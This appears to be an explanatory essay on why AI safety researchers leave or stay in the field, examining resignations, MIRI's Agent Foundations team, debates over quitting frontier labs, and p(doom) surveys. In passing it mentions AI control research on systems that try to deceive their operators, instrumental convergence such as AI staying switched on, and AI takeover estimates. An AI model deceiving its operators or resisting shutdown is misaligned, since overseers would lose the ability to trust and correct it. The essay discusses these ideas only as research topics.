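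OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. He said it was also tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model that had failed the company's own safety tests, which is some evidence for his account. But a company can hold back one model and still have the hurried culture that Robinson described.

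Robinson has since made his case in interviews, including one on NPR, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). He disclosed in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, and wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Some readers were unconvinced and demanded that people who resign for reasons of conscience reveal how many shares they own.

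### How news reports merge the reasons

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) placed Robinson in a "growing chorus" of employees raising alarms. The phrase is accurate in that many of them thought the companies were being careless, but it is less useful for understanding what they thought about alignment. Robinson wanted different management and outside regulation, Coxon wanted an end to the race, and Sharma, whose resignation reporters had also categorized as AI safety news, wanted to write.

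In February, Tech Brew (2026) covered an even wider mixture of departures from AI companies, including that of a woman at OpenAI who had opposed a planned adult conversation mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. These are serious objections to a product, but they have nothing to do with whether anyone can align a superintelligence, and a person who makes them might think that extinction is a fantasy.

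Dismissals can be confused with resignations. Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI executive, objected that outsiders couldn't judge such a drastic step without knowing what kind of information was involved. 新智元 treated the dismissals and Robinson's resignation as a single defeat for the company's safety faction, but Bot Mutiny pointed out that the technology news site TechCrunch had reported no connection between them. Dismissed researchers haven't chosen to give up safety work, and they may well look for another job in it.

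The same person can also have more than one of these reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He added that no company had solved alignment and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. Adler thus objected to the race and was pessimistic about the research, and his pessimism depended on the race. If governments enforced a halt, he would presumably have fewer doubts about alignment, whereas a researcher who thinks the problem has no solution would remain just as doubtful.

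Kokotajlo, Coxon and Robinson weren't doing technical safety research when they resigned, and Leike continued doing it elsewhere. Sharma is the only technical safety researcher named here who announced that he was leaving the subject altogether, and his letter doesn't show that he was pessimistic about alignment.

### People who leave quietly

Journalists can only report the departures they hear about. Goldman named ten people who had left OpenAI besides Kokotajlo and Saunders, and quoted a public explanation from one of them, Leike. A few others, including Schulman, explained their departures elsewhere. For the rest, outsiders have only Kokotajlo's suspicion that they agreed with him.

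Some who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's shares and released former staff from the agreements. But people who had left earlier were already used to saying nothing, and researchers who hope to work in the industry again still have reason to soften their criticism.

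Publicity is also unpleasant and takes work. Robinson hired professionals to help with his. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, and strangers argued about his motives and his lack of evidence. Someone who is exhausted, or who just wants to teach, may prefer to leave quietly, thanking their colleagues and updating their employment history.

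People who have lost hope are also less likely to speak out because a public resignation is an attempt to change something. Kokotajlo wanted legislation, Coxon wanted other researchers to speak up, and Robinson wanted outside pressure on companies. Someone who believes that neither research nor politics can help has much less to gain from a warning, and might think it cruel to frighten people about a disaster they can't prevent. Outsiders may therefore be less likely to hear about hopelessness than about any other reason for leaving.

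Suppose 40 safety researchers leave AI companies in a year, 20 because they distrust their employer and 20 because they think alignment is hopeless. Half of those who distrust their employer explain themselves in public, but only a tenth of those who have lost hope do. Outsiders will hear from ten distrustful people and two hopeless ones. They will conclude that hopelessness causes one departure in six, when it actually causes half of them. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rates.)

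But a researcher's silence about why they left is not evidence of despair. Goldman noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think the safety community exaggerates the threat to humanity. A safety researcher who gradually came to agree with them would also have little reason to announce it, especially to friends who still believed the danger was real. The same is true of one who left to earn more money, care for a sick parent or work on a more interesting problem.

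A few people leave safety research without leaving the company. In the summer of 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led its Preparedness team, to a different job. There is no resignation letter in such a case, but the effect on safety research is much the same as if he had left the company.

Sometimes the reason for a quiet departure becomes public anyway. Landymore gave the example of Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI who left without a public statement. Before leaving, he sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm, and the message reached the press. Without the leak, his departure would have looked like an ordinary job change. Cunningham studied the economic effects of AI, so he does not count as a safety researcher.

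## Pessimists who stay in technical research

Soares and Yudkowsky, who led MIRI, had set up its Agent Foundations team to do mathematical research, but by June 2024 they doubted that the work would produce significant results in time. MIRI announced in its newsletter that the team would leave at the end of the month. Senior staff had considered giving the researchers a different focus, or making them an independent group whose donations MIRI would handle, but decided that parting made more sense. Several of the researchers kept working on the same problems, and two years later they were colleagues again.

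### The Agent Foundations team after MIRI

Abram Demski, a member of the team, had been out of a job for just over a month when he asked the public to fund his research through monthly pledges on Patreon. He had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that ended with the team's departure, and later time on grant applications and job hunting, but he still had no funding. Readers thought he was asking for too little. One had picked the $50 tier partly because it was the highest, and another wanted him to add a tier at $10,000 a month, enough to pay a researcher's whole salary.

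People inside and outside MIRI had told Demski that he should continue roughly as before. So some MIRI staff apparently thought the work was worth doing, even though MIRI had stopped paying for it.

His main question is when an AI system that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that made it safe. A system that designs a more intelligent successor can't predict in detail what the successor will do, so it can trust the successor only on general grounds, such as a good understanding of the successor's goals. People face the same difficulty when they build a system smarter than they are.

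Demski did want to change how he worked. He felt somewhat burned out by MIRI's secrecy. The idea was that something would happen if the staff came up with a good enough result, but he was never sure what. He also thought that secret research went more slowly because outsiders couldn't respond to it, though some at MIRI disagreed. If he was right, secrecy caused part of the slow progress that discouraged Soares, so that slow progress is weaker evidence that the problems are too hard.

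In 2026 Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat formed a new Agent Foundations team with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, which focuses on getting AI systems to do alignment research. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they would create new theory for understanding minds, in the spirit of the MIRI team. Their early projects concern concepts, trust between agents, and the foundations of game theory, the mathematics of how agents respond to each other's choices.

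An engineer can work out whether a bridge will hold a load it has never carried. AI developers can't make a similar prediction about a superintelligence that has kept learning, modified itself and interacted with other AI systems. Gillen hopes that theory will let people ask more precise questions about such a system. He thinks people need a fundamentally better understanding of minds before they can build a superintelligence without wiping out all life on Earth.

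He doesn't expect to have that understanding soon. He thinks most AI safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Partly for this reason, he generally prioritizes work to delay or stop the race over technical research. But he also sees value in "continuing to chip away at the knowledge needed for alignment", so he does that.

Gillen's choice to stay is consistent with his pessimism, because a halt would make the theory more useful. His views otherwise sound a lot like those of Owen, the imaginary researcher who thought the theory would take decades and had a strong reason to leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that governments stop the race for thirty years. The team's theory would come too late to help without a halt, but if one happens, the team's early start raises the chance that it ends safely by one percentage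 point. The research then adds 0.1 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival, and doubling the chance of a halt would double that contribution. So if MIRI's campaign makes a halt more likely, Gillen has more reason to continue this research, even though MIRI has stopped funding it.

MIRI's leaders could agree with all this and still have been right to part with the team, because an institute can move its budget from mathematicians to writers within a year, while a mathematician who moves into campaigning has to learn a new job.

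Gillen worried that the automation work at his new employer, Resolution, might speed up the race and reduce the time left, because an AI system that is good at alignment research may well be good at AI research in general. His best guess was that Resolution would only make good use of abilities that AI systems already have. He wrote that by joining, the team was not endorsing everything else Resolution does, morally or technically, and that he didn't know how much AI would help with the theory.

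He also wants the team to work out of curiosity. Philosophers and economists have long worked on some of its questions, and he thinks researchers motivated only by the danger too easily drift away from the confusions they most need to resolve. Curiosity also helps explain why very pessimistic people stay. When the chance of solving a problem in time looks poor, people who enjoy it have more reason to keep working on it than people who took it up only out of alarm.

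### What the people who stay believe

Gillen gave no p(doom) in his announcement. Evan Hubinger, who left MIRI's research staff for Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He called this his personal view in a statement quoted in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low, so his figure concerns systems that companies have yet to build. The figure is also only a lower limit, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%.

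Cynics sometimes take such statements for advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Benton (2026), whom Hubinger used to manage, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hubinger is sincere and had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before anyone made money from language models.

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to deceive its operators. When a forum user asked him in 2026 for his probability of human extinction within ten years, he put the probability of AI takeover in that period at about 35%. People might survive a takeover, so his figure for extinction is presumably lower. Control research suits someone with his views because it can be useful even if alignment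 fails.

In 2023, a year before he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He assigned 15 points to systems that humans build and seven to systems that AI builds later. He warned readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said that his answer might be 33% one day and 66% another. If Hubinger's and Shlegeris's estimates vary as much as Christiano's, the gap between them may be a very poor measure of how much the two disagree.

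None of the three is pessimistic enough to test the idea that people with extreme estimates leave. If a piece of research lowers the log odds of doom by 0.1, as in the earlier calculation, it would reduce a 35% risk by about 2.2 percentage points and a 10% risk by about 0.9. On those assumptions, Shlegeris, at 35%, has more reason to do safety research than someone at 10%, and more than twenty times as much as someone at 99%.

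Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls Roman Yampolskiy an AI safety scientist and gives his risk estimate as 99 percent or more. He argues in much of his academic work that people cannot control a superintelligence. A researcher who is certain that alignment will fail can still try to prove it, and a proof would help anyone campaigning for a halt.

Some people stay at AI companies because they don't share the pessimists' view of research or politics. One such researcher, responding to a call for safety researchers to demand a ban on superintelligence, thought a ban wasn't remotely achievable politically and didn't believe alignment was so hard that every plan based on current methods was doomed.

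### The case for staying at an AI company

In the autumn of 2026, after Coxon's resignation, people who agreed that the danger was serious argued about whether worried researchers should still work at frontier companies. In *Against SURA*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defended those who stay. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that worried companies should stop and worried employees should quit, whatever their competitors do.

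Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. Plan C is for a world where governments fail to agree on one. If the companies most concerned about alignment were six months ahead of the rest, they would stop together just before superintelligence, spend the six months on alignment with the help of their nearly superintelligent systems, and release the result shortly before a less careful rival caught up. Alexander called this dangerous but found it hard to think of anything better if the race continues. Plan C can work only if the leading companies have good alignment teams, so he objected to demands that would empty those teams while making a pause little or no more likely.

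An older argument for staying is that someone less worried will fill the post. A person who put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50% made this argument in a reply under an appeal called *Do you work at an AI lab?* They expected the replacement to be almost as good at making AI more powerful but to care much less about the danger. They also wanted worried staff to be there when many employees might together persuade their bosses to pause or move resources into alignment.

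The person who wrote the appeal suggested a strike. The commenter thought that anyone who went on strike then would lose their job, but that a strike might accomplish something in a year or two. There are now signs of the internal dissent the commenter hoped for. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, summarised an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. People inside the companies are also debating whether to train new ones at all. Employees who had already quit could not take part in that debate, though it isn't clear yet whether those who stayed will change any decision.

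The replacement argument also leaves out what employees do after they leave. They can put the same effort into opposing the company from outside. In one online exchange, a critic of the argument thought Kokotajlo had done more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have done by staying. The other participant expected that if enough worried people also left, the companies would disclose less and play down more incidents. Using invented figures, they guessed that such an exodus might slow AI by 1% and reduce awareness of the risk among its developers by 10%. The concern applies especially to incidents that outsiders learn about only if someone inside insists on reporting them.

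Even a tiny chance of success can justify staying. Suppose a safety researcher raises humanity's chance of survival from 20% to 20.01%, which would be well worth a career. But her work might also help the company build superintelligence sooner. If each month of delay adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of survival, speeding up development by an hour lowers it by less than 0.001 points, which hardly matters, but speeding it up by a day lowers it by 0.02, twice what she contributed. Nobody can measure a researcher's contribution or the acceleration she causes well enough to say whether she is doing good on balance.

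Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why a technique's effect on safety is hard to separate from its effect on capability. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that would get high ratings. Christiano and other researchers developed the method partly for safety, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell to the public. Defenders of company research argue that future alignment techniques will be useful in the same two ways, so anyone who refuses to make AI more capable will contribute nothing to alignment either. One safety researcher at OpenAI compromises by studying how models learn to get high ratings without doing what people wanted, while avoiding work on improving the method.

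### The case for leaving

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, began from the simpler principle that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop. He accepted that a global pause may well not happen, and thought Alexander's strongest point was that many of the ways humanity might survive involve Plan C. But he expected, without being sure, that reasonable versions of quitting and raising the alarm would help even Plan C.

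He also thought it obvious that resignations get attention, and Coxon's did. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders shared Coxon's concerns and promised a bill that would pause AI development and outlaw superintelligence. Sanders had already called for regulation, so the resignation may not have changed his mind, but it gave him a good occasion to act.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that anyone can use the reasoning behind Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he compared it to the view that America must win the AI race because Americans are the good guys. Alexander's version is far more thoughtful, but by either argument, people who trust themselves should build dangerous technology quickly, before someone worse does. If several groups act on this reasoning, each gives the others a reason to hurry.

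Alexander answered with comparisons, which Pace (2026) quoted and disputed in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander hates war, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace instead imagined drug cartels in Mexico arming themselves to overthrow the government, and citizens who plan to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stopped the cartels, it would be unlikely to reward the citizens.

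The comparison with Ukraine fails because a Ukrainian victory wouldn't kill all Ukrainians, whereas a careful company that builds a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, just as a careless one could. How much this matters depends on how much safer the careful company is. If the risk of extinction is 40% when the careful company wins the race and 60% when the careless one does, the careful company's safety researchers have an excellent reason to stay. If the figures are 95% and 96%, they are helping to run the race in order to lower the risk by one percentage point. People who disagree about whether quitting is virtuous may therefore be disagreeing about how much alignment research can achieve under pressure.

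Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that a company unilaterally stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products. It could start again if nobody else paused in response. Worried employees would keep their jobs and do more safety work than before. Irving also doubted Alexander's assumption that companies would more readily agree to pause if others did too. To keep such an agreement, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors are cooperating, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

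### Leaving a company without leaving research

The most prominent call to quit came from Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create deep learning. In an open letter to AI researchers that October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he acknowledged that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. He still wanted them to leave, because the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough.

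But Bengio was recruiting people for technical research. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that will not scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. He wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work, and that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people. He had "never been more confident" that researchers were on a path to AI that stays under human control. A reader may discount this a little because he was recruiting, but it is far from despair about alignment.

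Benton had made a similar move a few weeks earlier. He left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of companies' AI systems. He thought AI agents smarter than any person might arrive within a couple of years, and that humanity might not survive their arrival. He was still optimistic that people could build the technical tools needed to hold AI progress to its current pace, but he didn't expect governments to restrain companies while outsiders couldn't see what the companies were doing.

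Benton's new job also illustrates a third reason for pessimists to do technical work, which is that campaigners need evidence. In their article on the book's anniversary, Yudkowsky and colleagues relied on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face when they wrote that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Advocates can demand such investigations, but carrying them out requires people who can interpret the logs.

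A researcher who leaves a company for METR or LawZero stays in the field, but the move may still change the field's average risk estimate slightly. If a researcher who puts the risk at 50% moves to a nonprofit and the company replaces her with a newcomer who puts it at 10%, the field gains a member and its average probably falls.

### Do the gloomiest people still follow the research?

A participant in an online discussion about working at AI companies noticed that people who were especially pessimistic about alignment didn't seem to engage much with current technical research. The participant found this suspicious and asked for counterexamples. They thought there was a good chance that humanity would lose even though all the necessary ideas already existed, because nobody had developed them far enough.

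One such idea was gradient routing. Normally, training on any text can change numbers throughout a neural network. With gradient routing, developers confine the changes from certain material, such as texts on making viruses, to one part of the network, which they can later delete. The participant believed that a good enough method of making models unlearn things would come close to solving AI safety by itself. Developers would have to use the technique from the start of a large and expensive training run, so a company that ignored it couldn't easily add it afterwards.

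If pessimists have stopped following such work, their estimates may rise after they leave. A former researcher will hear about every serious failure, because incidents such as an AI system breaking into another company make the news. She is much less likely to hear that an obscure method worked better than expected, and her new colleagues in a campaign have little reason to tell her. Her p(doom) could go from 70% to 90% in three years even if the balance of evidence hasn't changed.

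The cases don't support the strongest form of the claim. Krueger was still publishing technical work in 2025. Gillen's team works on the problem full time. Yudkowsky and his co-authors follow events closely, and in September 2026 they gave a detailed account of that year's incidents, with links to investigations by companies, METR and the UK government's testers.

A weaker version of the claim, that these pessimists know the field's failures better than its recent progress, is more plausible. Much of what the MIRI authors discussed was about failures. Gillen's team studies current research, but mostly theory. Hubinger and Shlegeris, who work much more closely with experiments on today's models, have published estimates far below those of MIRI's leaders. Another forum user agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that MIRI's old research was unlikely to yield much, but named four other theoretical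 approaches that looked promising. As far as this user knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had been aware of only one of them. That is one outsider's impression of what two people had read, and a proper test would ask many researchers for their p(doom) and what they know of recent results.

Pessimists reply that they know about the research but think it doesn't address the hard part of the problem. In the discussion of gradient routing, one said that without a slowdown to give developers time to apply existing ideas, the chance that those ideas could protect people from a superintelligence was perhaps as low as 5%. Yudkowsky's objection to Chris Olah's work in 2022 was similar. He thought the work might reveal a bad plan inside a system but not how to build a system without one, and someone who believes this doesn't need to read each new paper on finding bad plans.

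Believing that a method fails on the hard part of the problem is a good reason to skip that line of research, but a weaker reason to skip all research, because nobody can know that a method fails there without knowing roughly how it works. It would help if pessimists said in advance which results would change their minds. Suppose developers could remove a model's ability to deceive its evaluators, and the ability did not come back as the model became much more capable. A pessimist whose p(doom) would fall in response has a reason to keep up with the field, while one whose p(doom) wouldn't change with any result loses nothing by ignoring it. But other people then have less reason to treat the second pessimist's estimate as informed by research.

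MIRI's leaders were already very pessimistic while they were doing technical research, so leaving it can't have been the original cause of their pessimism. But MIRI's researchers had always worked at some distance from mainstream machine learning, so the case doesn't show that such distance is harmless.

People who stay close to the work can also drift, but toward worrying less. Bengio wrote that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his research was harmless in order to keep doing what he loved. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own part of it as safe as possible, even when they saw a decent chance of disaster. Playing down warnings lowers a person's p(doom), while accepting the race leaves it high but gives them little reason to think about it.

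If those who leave become more worried and those who stay become less so, comparing the two groups later will exaggerate how much their estimates differed when the first group left. For example, a former researcher who now puts the risk at 90% may have put it at 70% when they left, so the estimate the field lost was 70%. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to ask people for their estimates before they leave and again a few years later.

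## What surveys of the field have measured, and whom they reached

Nobody appears to have followed researchers over time. In the published surveys each person answered once, and three of those surveys collected something close to a p(doom) from people in the field. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports answers that safety and governance researchers gave in August 2020. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) covers a similar group, surveyed in May 2021. Both are dated, since people answered them more than a year before ChatGPT came out and before MIRI turned to campaigning. The best recent figures come from leaders of the field who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about threats to humanity's survival, in February 2026.

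| Survey | What people estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 75 of 135 (56%) | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Future drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research | 44 of about 117 (38%) | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | the same 44 | 30% | about 40% |
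| Summit, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

In every row the mean is well above the median, because a minority gave very high estimates. If a survey missed a few of these people because they had left technical work, the mean would fall more than the median.

### The 2020 survey

Clarke and colleagues wrote to researchers at about a dozen organisations, including MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, and to independent researchers these organisations recommended. They defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Wars and deliberate misuse counted if AI had played an essential part, so some of the 10% is unrelated to alignment.

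A researcher who had resigned and continued independently could still have received the questionnaire. So could one who had moved into policy, because several of the organisations worked on governance. Someone who had taken an ordinary software job or stopped thinking about AI probably would not have received it.

The survey also included a rare question about how much the work helps. Respondents estimated the risk in a world where AI safety and governance got no further work or money from people in effective altruism, longtermism and rationality, three overlapping movements that took up AI risk early. The mean estimate rose from 23% to 32%, and the median from 10% to 25%. So on average, respondents expected this further work and money to remove nine percentage points of risk, more than a quarter of the 32%.

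A respondent who thought the effort was hopeless would have given the same answer to both questions. Clarke and colleagues published only abbreviated results, so outsiders can't tell how many people gave matching answers, or whether those people had the highest risk estimates. The full answers would let outsiders test directly whether people still in the field who think the risk is high also tend to think it is hard to reduce.

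### The 2021 survey

In a note on his question about too little research, Bensinger asked people to compare the actual future with one in which humanity made an enormous effort. For example, ten thousand top researchers, running as digital copies of human brains, might work on safety for what felt to them like 200 years, well before AGI arrived. Without that comparison in mind, it is easy to misread the question as a measure of hope.

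Owen, the imaginary researcher who thinks the theory needs decades and that there isn't that much time, would answer 80%, because 200 years would be enough. A person who thought alignment was impossible would give a low figure for this question and a high one for the question about AI systems doing something nobody intended. One respondent gave 20% and 90%, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient. The gap between a person's two answers is therefore some evidence of what they think research could achieve in principle, but very little evidence of whether they expect it to succeed in time.

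Bensinger tried to include people who had moved on. He wrote to people who had recently left OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who worked there at the time, had suggested most of them. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations to pass the survey to colleagues who had done a lot of past work on long-term AI topics. Respondents could tick a box saying they were doing, or had done, a lot of technical safety research. A researcher who had moved to communications at the same institute could therefore still have answered and been counted as a technical researcher.

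Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI only a few months before the survey, so many of OpenAI's recent leavers had probably changed employers without giving up technical work. MIRI is the more interesting case, because its secret research programme had just failed and some of its staff had left. Bensinger sent the survey to the people on MIRI's research team in May 2021, so a former member who had lost hope after the failure and found a job outside the field would not have received it.

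Bensinger had expected more pessimism than he found. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a permanent disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Among the technical researchers in his survey who named one of those organisations, 10 of 15 gave a probability above 10% on the question about too little research. He thought views in the field had partly shifted since 2017. Departures could also have contributed, but 15 people are too few to show it.

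### Why the 2021 estimates were higher

The median answer in the 2020 survey was 10%. Nine months later, the median answer was 30% for AI systems not doing what people intended. This is odd, because the 2020 definition was broader and should have produced higher answers.

Some of the difference comes from MIRI, whose staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and only one of 43 in the earlier one. Bensinger also worked at MIRI, and respondents who knew his views may have leaned towards them. But MIRI can't explain all of the difference, because the median in his survey was still 26% without MIRI's staff and the people who named no employer.

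The answer format may also have affected the estimates. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of percentages, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal, while Bensinger let people enter their own figures. One person who took a survey in August 2020, apparently Clarke and colleagues', later recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things they expected many respected colleagues to put at 10%. This person answered honestly anyway, but others may have lowered their figures.

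Whatever the exact causes, results differed by 20 percentage points between two surveys less than a year apart that used different recipient lists and different forms. The departure of a handful of pessimists would move the median much less than that. Comparing successive surveys therefore can't reveal exit selection unless the same people run both in the same way.

### Leaders at the 2026 summit

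The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, and don't include a response rate. Half of them put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment between 14% and 50%. Nine people, or 15%, put it at 70% or above. The highest answer was 95%, and no one answered below 5%.

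The word "disempowerment" makes these figures hard to interpret as a p(doom). One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, and added that this might not be bad. Others didn't count a loss of control as disempowerment if human values still had a large influence on what happened.

A technical researcher who founds a campaign might become more likely to be invited to the summit, so exit selection should affect this survey less than it would a survey of researchers. The survey still misses anyone who withdraws completely, as Mrinank Sharma did that month. It would probably also miss a researcher who became an ordinary volunteer in someone else's campaign, because the summit is for leaders.

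Attendees also chose up to three fields that should get significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. If everyone had used all three choices and spread them evenly, each field would have got about 21%, so technical research was only moderately below average. Its low ranking does not necessarily mean that attendees had given up on alignment, because the question was about additional resources, and a person can think technical work is essential but believe that advocacy is shorter of money.

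Memos attendees wrote for the meeting don't suggest general despair either. Some thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten human survival if the models were much more capable. They also disagreed about whether using AI to do alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

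#### The complaint about who was there

When the organisers published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Jan objected that they had selected attendees partly for sharing one cluster of views. He said that attendees had then read memos by prominent members of that cluster before answering, and that the write-up presented the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than Jan implied, since many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading much.

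Another commenter listed five groups outside the main cluster that the description "leaders and key thinkers" ought to include. Two of them, the people around MIRI and around the campaign group PauseAI, include many of the most pessimistic people in the debate. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five groups had been "decently" represented, but did not claim that this was enough. The commenter had expected this, and said a better test was whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, which for MIRI's side would mean Yudkowsky and LessWrong's Oliver Habryka.

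The attendee didn't say which groups were missing, so the exchange doesn't show that pessimists in particular were scarce. They may have been, since even a campaigner who leads a large organisation might not be invited. If so, the summit's average is too low for much the same reason that a survey of researchers would be.

### Surveys of technical researchers alone

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked only technical safety researchers for their p(doom), though a few projects come close.

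*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey that Severin Field emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference. He received 111 replies, about 9% of them from safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents rated their agreement with various statements on a scale from 1 to 5. On the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

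Even a much larger sample of fellows would provide little evidence about departures, because fellows are just entering the field and have had less time than established researchers to become discouraged.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) reports that alignment researchers generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing projects covered the range of plausible approaches well. The respondents were still doing the research, so doubt about the field's progress is evidently common among those who stay, and doubt alone can't distinguish them from those who leave. A researcher might also see gaps in the existing approaches as a reason to stay and try something new.

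Interviews can reveal researchers' reasons for leaving better than a percentage can. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the nonprofit FAR.AI asked researchers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and to say how it would most likely happen and what people should do about it. Asking former researchers the same questions would show whether they left because of the size of the danger or the state of the research.

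The most recent survey of specialists is by CaML, a research group that put questions about alignment to a panel of 15 people in July 2026 and planned to compare their answers with those of forum readers. The questions include whether safety benchmarks will become useless. The panel includes Scott Alexander, the blogger who defended staying at AI companies, which shows how loosely people use the term "alignment researcher". Under a definition that broad, a researcher who stopped doing experiments and started writing essays about AI could still count as an alignment researcher.

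### Does entry selection inflate the estimates?

People in the field give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers, asked in 2023 about the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The summit's median was five times as high, even though its question covered only the years to 2100 and the 2023 question had no deadline.

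Critics put this down to entry selection. One forum user compared relying on alignment researchers' opinions to noticing that theologians mostly believe in God.

The public event, at Harvard, shows how strongly attendance can select for worried people. Before it began, audience members, who had only come to hear about the subject, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, well above the mean for the leaders at the summit. The two means aren't strictly comparable, because the Harvard form offered broad ranges and its question added the word "unimpeded" to describe AI's advance. But if an audience can be this worried before an event starts, new recruits to the field may well have high estimates before they do any research.

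Some pessimists reply that people become more worried as they study alignment, which would make the field's high average risk estimate a sign of knowledge. Field's survey partly fits this, since the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. But people who find an argument silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary, so the same pattern would appear even if study changed nobody's mind.

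In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said that since their first year in the field they had lowered their estimate for the scenario in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world. This is some evidence against the claim that study increases worry, but respondents may just have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. The survey would also have missed any researcher who had raised their estimate, despaired and left.

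A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear disarmament also tend to enter their fields because they are worried, and that few leave after becoming less worried. Their alarm can't show which danger is the greatest, because specialists in each field could make the same claim about their own. Better evidence would come from the arguments themselves, or from people who did not choose the subject because it frightened them.

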